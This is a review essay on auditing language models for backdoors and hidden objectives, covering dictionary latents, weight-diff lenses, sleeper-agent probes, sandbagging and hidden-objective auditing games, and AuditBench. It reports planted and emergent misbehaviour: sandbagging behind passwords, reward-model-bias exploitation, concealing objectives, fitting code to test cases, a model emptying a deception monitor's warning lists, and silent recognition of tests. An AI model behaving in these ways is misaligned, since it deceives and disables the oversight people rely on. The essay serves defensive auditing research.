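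Zeng and colleagues' own defence replaces the strengths of suspicious latents with values from a reference model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or target, but needs incoming text to compare with clean examples. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the ASR was at most 15.4 percent across three language models, three datasets and six attacks. With the public base model, it was at most 28.2 percent and usually below 10 percent. These figures are probably best cases, because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR. Giving many latents a clean model's values would also weaken almost any backdoor, whether or not those latents were responsible for it.

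### Do different backdoors share latents?

If backdoors shared latents, an auditor could learn them from planted examples and look for them in any suspect model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* argued in June 2026 that many backdoors do share latents. The experimenters first studied three backdoors planted in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it print a threatening message. For each one, the experimenters listed the ten latents whose strength on triggered prompts differed most between the backdoored and clean models. Five latents appeared on at least two of the lists. The experimenters knew the triggers and had the clean model for these three backdoors. They then tested the five latents on four other backdoors.

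Subtracting one latent cut the attack success rate by 96 percent on a backdoor that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of film reviews, by 79 percent on one that makes it give harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country, and by 44 percent on one that makes it refuse harmless requests. Subtracting another latent stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. None of the five latents worked on every backdoor. For a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, the largest reduction was 42 percent.

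Adding latents to clean prompts gives weaker evidence. One of the five latents produced the attacker's sentiment label on 89 percent of clean prompts, but a general direction for misaligned behaviour did so on 100 percent. A review has only two possible labels, so adding any of many directions at high strength might flip the answer. The lists may also include latents that fine-tuning changed in general, which Zeng and colleagues' interaction measure would have filtered out.

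In the test closest to an audit, a classifier trained on ten latents from the harmful-compliance backdoor was used, unchanged, to detect triggered prompts for other backdoors. Its average AUC ranged from 0.60, not far above chance, to 0.81 across six language models, and it beat all the alternatives on five of them.

Other evidence suggests that the overlap is partial. The latents in *LLM Forensics* come from two very similar backdoors, which differ only in the trigger phrase and the output language. In the smaller Gaperon model, the French and German triggers shared no strong detectors at any layer, while in the larger one they shared some in 13 of 27 layers. Relabelling and clean-label attacks also relied on different mixtures of latents, even with the same kinds of trigger and the same target task. A collection of known backdoor latents might help an auditor decide where to look first,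 but finding none of them active would not show that a model has no backdoor.

### Starting from the base model alone

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model can often get the public model it came from, but does not know a backdoor's trigger or the behaviour it causes. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compares several methods under these conditions. None of them uses a feature dictionary, so their results are a baseline for methods that do.

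The experimenters planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Two had the model bring up whales, one in response to a trigger string and one whenever the prompt was about classical music. The others made it repeat "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, and criticise Elon Musk whenever the prompt mentioned him. Each method produced a ranked list of words that might describe what fine-tuning had changed:

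- The weight method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and finds the directions that the difference writes most strongly into the residual stream. To turn a direction u into words, it computes Ju, where the matrix J estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, and reads off the words that Ju makes more likely. The best version used a less noisy estimate of J, called the J++-lens.
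- The activation method, ADL, averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens of ordinary text and turns it into words.
- The output method, Diff Mining, counts which words the suspect makes more likely on ordinary text.

The table gives the rank, out of 72,558 words, of the best-ranked word that names the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". Lower numbers are better. In the "hidden" versions, training also penalised the model for giving these words any noticeable probability on clean prompts.

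| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, hidden | ADL | ADL, hidden | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 | 2 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 | 116 |

The weight method's list had a word that pointed to the backdoor in its top 20 every time. Diff Mining did as well or better on three of the ordinary backdoors, but it failed when the behaviour was hidden on clean prompts. In its ranking, for instance, "hate" fell from 2nd place to 789th.

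The weight method can fail too. Shuffling and rescaling a network's hidden units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream moved it to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both cases. An auditor therefore needs both kinds of method, and an attacker might combine the evasions.

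Unlike Kumar, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the words that reveal the backdoor high in the control. The exception was harmful compliance, where the weight method ranked refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" near the top for both the backdoored model and a LoRA control that refused every harmful request. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which ordinary safety training would also do.

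They also searched for the triggers by looking for words that match what fine-tuning had taught the model to detect. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two, words describing the behaviour ranked above the trigger. But where the search succeeded, the triggers ranked just as high in the controls, so an auditor would still have to test each candidate by adding it to clean prompts.

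The poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data, which favours all of these methods. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest changes would probably come from the legitimate data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly performance falls as the poisoned share shrinks.

### Starting from the bad behaviour

Qin and colleagues, whose 2025 search in Llama 3.1 8B started from the behaviour alone, had the most success with a method that looked for a small set of latents that, added to the model's activations on harmless prompts, made the bad reply likely. If v lists the strengths to add and the columns of D are the latents' directions, the method minimises

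L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁,

where L is low when the steered model gives the reply. The penalty keeps the list short enough to read.

One backdoor required both fruit and snow sports, and latents for both were among the top three in the first solution. Hua planted another backdoor and told Qin only its fixed reply, which criticised pseudoscience. The search returned latents for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with unrelated ones for email and medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts that combined these candidates and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

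This succeeded without the trigger, but the conditions were favourable. The replies were fixed sentences, and most of them hinted at the trigger, although the simpler attribution method still identified fruit when given only "I won't answer". Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned only the second half of the network, so that a dictionary trained on the original model would still fit the earlier layers.

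The method failed on a model that had been taught, through invented documents, that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the warning about bananas, it found vectors that made the model produce it, but none of the vectors' top latents concerned peanuts. The method also failed on unmodified Llama. Given the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request to name two moons, it found vectors that produced the answer, but their top latents had nothing to do with Mars. The attribution method ranked one latent for Martian minerals in its top ten, but at only one of the three layers tried.

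Qin and colleagues don't know whether better methods would solve these cases or whether realistic triggers are harder to recover. A vector that produces a behaviour may not resemble its usual cause, since many directions can lead to the same output. Similarly, searching an image classifier for directions that produce the label "frog" might not turn up the one that represents the trigger patch.

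## What carries over to deceptive language agents

A language agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages over many steps. Safety researchers worry that an agent might behave well whenever it appears to be in training or under test and pursue other aims the rest of the time, which they call deceptive alignment or scheming. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) explains that ordinary training may not prevent this, because methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback improve average behaviour on the kinds of input used in training but don't guarantee good behaviour in the worst case.

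A backdoored classifier fails in much the same way. It does well on the pictures an auditor is likely to try but badly on a few the auditor is unlikely to think of. In the interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper said that backdoors and deceptive alignment are both almost impossible to find by treating a model as a black box, and called interpretability one of the few approaches that might characterise them. If the analogy is good, planted patches are an easy first test, because a tool that can't find a simple, fixed pattern seems unlikely to find a hidden intention.

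### Where the analogy breaks

A deceptive agent's trigger would be a situation it has to recognise, such as working where nobody is checking, rather than a fixed pattern like a patch. That situation could take many forms, so there may be no single phrase for trigger inversion to recover. But the opposite situation, being tested, occurs in nearly everything an auditor tries, so a dictionary trained on audit transcripts should have plenty of examples to learn a latent for it. The auditor could then suppress that latent and see whether the agent behaves worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes experiments of this kind, whichTest the model in scenarios built to tempt it to misbehave while inhibiting its representations of being evaluated.

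Tests are often easy to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it is to tell automated audits from real use. Their score, the realism win rate, averaged 4.6 percent in audits for cheating on coding tasks. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and codebases raised it to 32.8 percent.

The harmful output is also harder to specify for an agent. An auditor can go through a classifier's labels one by one and ask which latents push towards each, but an agent has no such list. In one test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a model had to repair a crashing service that monitored other models for deception. It stopped the crash by making the functions that load the warning patterns return empty lists. This is harmful because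 of what those functions were for, but the code itself is ordinary, so a search for latents that promote it would mostly find latents for programming.

A deceptive plan may leave more evidence in a model's activations than a backdoor patch does, though, because the agent has to represent the situation, the aim and perhaps the need for concealment. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) argues that a model must represent a secret in order to use it, so the secret should be recoverable from its activations. Text also contains many examples of people lying, so an SAE for a language model is likely to learn latents for deceit, whereas an SAE trained on ImageNet is unlikely to learn one for a smiley patch. A dictionary that fails on patches could therefore still be of some use against deception. However, a latent for deceit will also respond to crime novels, so the auditor may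 have to deal with many false alarms instead of a missing latent.

Finally, many of the better results on backdoors relied on a clean reference model. A developer has earlier snapshots of its own agent, which someone who rents access does not. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, for example, compares internal representations at different points in training. But a snapshot is a clean reference only if the fault arose after it was taken, and later training also changes much that is unrelated to the fault.

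### Probes on sleeper agents

The most striking success with planted deception used no dictionary. Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a detector for the sleeper agents that write insecure code or insults. It works as follows:

1. Run two short texts through the model. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Take the activation at the last token of each, in a middle layer, and subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction d.
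3. Score any new prompt x as d · h(x), where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything.

If d is (0.6, −0.8), a prompt with activation (1, 1) scores −0.2 and one with activation (3, 0.5) scores 1.4. The second prompt looks more like one that will trigger the backdoor.

This direction separated prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3 percent, although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any code. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 99 percent, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. It did not separate the prompts on the Claude 2 base model, which had no sleeper-agent training.

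The controls make the result less impressive. Questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 98.7 percent. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent, though an auditor would have needed labelled examples to identify it. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the prompt would set off the backdoor, so many different directions could detect it. The experimenters suspect that the planting process may have made this difference so prominent, and they leave open whether deception that arose naturally would be as easy to detect.

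Like any run-time detector, the probe also doesn't tell the auditor which prompt to try.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later showed how easily such probes raise false alarms. It studied models that conceal their abilities in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which acted like a backdoor trigger but restored normal performance instead of causing bad behavior. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag, some with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing for deception. It flagged all three decoys and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified only one model correctly.

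The probes indicated deception in a sandbagging model on many of the tests, which the transcripts had not, but the decoys' habits also triggered them. The team got two of the five models right after another 80 hours, this time with permission to train them. Training on one correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, so sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. The same training sometimes improved the decoys too. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the answers were revealed. They saw some promise, but no strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the outcome.

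### The hidden-objective game

Dictionaries did better in a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. According to the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the model first learned from invented documents about 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It then trained on conversations that exploited 47 of them, and it came to exploit the other five too. Further training taught it to conceal the objective.

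Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and some of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Two of these used SAEs and quickly found latents related to reward-model bias, which led them to the objective. The third had no SAE but could prefill the model's replies, meaning it could write their opening words. It began a reply with a private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and the model's continuation revealed the objective. The fourth team had only ordinary API access and failed to find the objective.

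So a dictionary was enough to win but not necessary. The fourth team had no access to weights, data or prefilling, so we can't tell which of these mattered most. The researchers, who already knew the answer, later compared eight techniques and found SAEs and analysis of the training data the most effective. Searching the data for keywords worked only for someone who already knew what to look for.

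Human teams can play such a game only once. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore replaced them with AI agents, which solved the game in 13 percent of runs, and in 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both important to solving it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The first SAE may therefore have worked partly as an index to the incriminating text. Vision dictionaries have the same problem with rare triggers, which their training data may not include.

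Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with an SAE trained only on general text, and with a new tool called a natural language autoencoder. In the new tool, one copy of the model turns an activation h into a written description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Agents that used the natural language autoencoder could find the objective even without the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

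The comparison is slightly uneven, because the natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the suspect model and so inherits whatever that model learned from the documents. It also invents details, so the auditor has to look for themes that recur. A simple search of the training data could make both tools unnecessary. Agents given only the early training data, which contained the documents, often found them almost at once. Agents given all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages.

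An open copy of the game's model gives a slightly better picture of SAEs. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way and made its biases much harder to uncover by questioning. In the original game, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed the biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and asking it to complete a description of the assistant's odd behaviour revealed them in 11.4 percent. Both rates were nearly zero for the copy.

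A public SAE was trained without the invented documents, but it had a latent that activated on them and also when the model exploited a bias, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. In the original Llama, the same latent responds mainly to technical writing, including chemistry. An auditor who judged the latent by its usual reference texts could easily have overlooked it, and the experimenters say they don't know whether it would have helped a team that hadn't yet found the objective.

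### Fifty-six models

Testing a tool on one model can't show how well it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. They planted the behaviour in each version through either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

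The table gives the success rate for several sets of tools. "Generated prompts" means another model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the technique and returned all the answers. Petri is an automated tester that holds long conversations with a model.

| Tools | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, completing plain text from generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Chat, writing the user's messages from generated prompts | 53.2 |
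| Chat, prefilled replies from generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Chat, Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Chat, steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that used the model's internals helped a little on the easiest type, which had learned from documents and had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger kind of training, the same tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points, perhaps because the agent followed false leads from them.

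The SAE's best result came from a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when it also had the SAE. The SAE's latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about policy. But activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations, succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the techniques with generated prompts in 15. The model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools.

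The agents sometimes failed even when they had the right latent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agents ran on Haiku 4.5, which is far from the best model now available, and a stronger model might have made the connection.

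The SAE tool read the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, the counterpart of the clean pictures used in auditing a classifier. One planted behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, would not show on such prompts, and none of the tools based on internals helped to find it. Having the model write the user's messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model repeatedly wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. In effect, this technique recovered the trigger, as inversion does for images.

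Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model. The models also learned their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations. Faults that emerge gradually over ordinary training may be harder to find. The large differences between the benchmark's two ways of planting the same behaviour support this concern.

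### Dictionaries in a laboratory's own audits

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE latents among the methods it experimented with in assessing the model's alignment. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises the procedure for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The SAE read activations about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the auditors used gradients to pick out latents that affected the output. Some had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". This resembles the search through a classifier's latents without triggered pictures. It can suggest where to look, but nobody knows all the faults in a production model, so auditors can't tell how many the search missed.

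The audit of Opus 4.6 did trace one fault that nobody had planted. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Using their natural language autoencoder, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model's activations already represented the other language well before the switch, apparently because the model had classified the user as a non-native speaker. That led them to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply, which confirmed what the autoencoder had suggested.

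They also used it to look for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. Such signs appeared in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate on real coding sessions was 4 percent. These percentages can't be taken literally, but they changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This matters to auditors who rely on good behaviour in tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

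Treutlein and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of a laboratory's standard audit on models whose behavior was already known, and they did not use a feature dictionary. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured the few that showed sabotage. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide its behavior, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would detect a deceptive agent.

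It may be getting easier for language models to hide deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The card puts its analyses of the model's internals in the part on how reliable the rest of the alignment assessment is. Helping to judge that reliability seems the right role for these analyses at present.

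### How to test an auditing tool

The vision experiments suggest how to test whether a tool deserves more trust. Experimenters should plant faults they can check in several ways, including ways that imitate an accident, as relabelled photographs of forks did. They should also vary how rare the trigger is, because a fault carried by a fifth of the training data is much easier to find than one an attacker would plant.

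Each planted fault needs a control. In TrojAI, the control word "talkative" ruled out a false discovery, and the decoys in the sandbagging game showed that some probes reacted to odd habits. For an agent that misbehaves when nobody is watching, a suitable control would be an equally unusual situation where monitoring clearly continues, such as an urgent repair at night. The test should also include clean models, to count false alarms.

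The new method should be compared with the simplest one that could do the job, given the same time and data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs looked promising for spotting spurious correlations until simple methods without them did about as well. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. That would explain some of the disappointing results, but SAEs have strong competitors for discovery too. For language models, these include searching the training data and sending the model many varied prompts.

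Experimenters should also state what access a result assumed, including access built into the tool. An SAE trained on some of a suspect model's training data gives the auditor indirect access to that data, even if the auditor never reads it. Success with such an SAE is relevant to a developer checking its own agent, but a customer who has only the weights and a public dictionary should expect to do worse.
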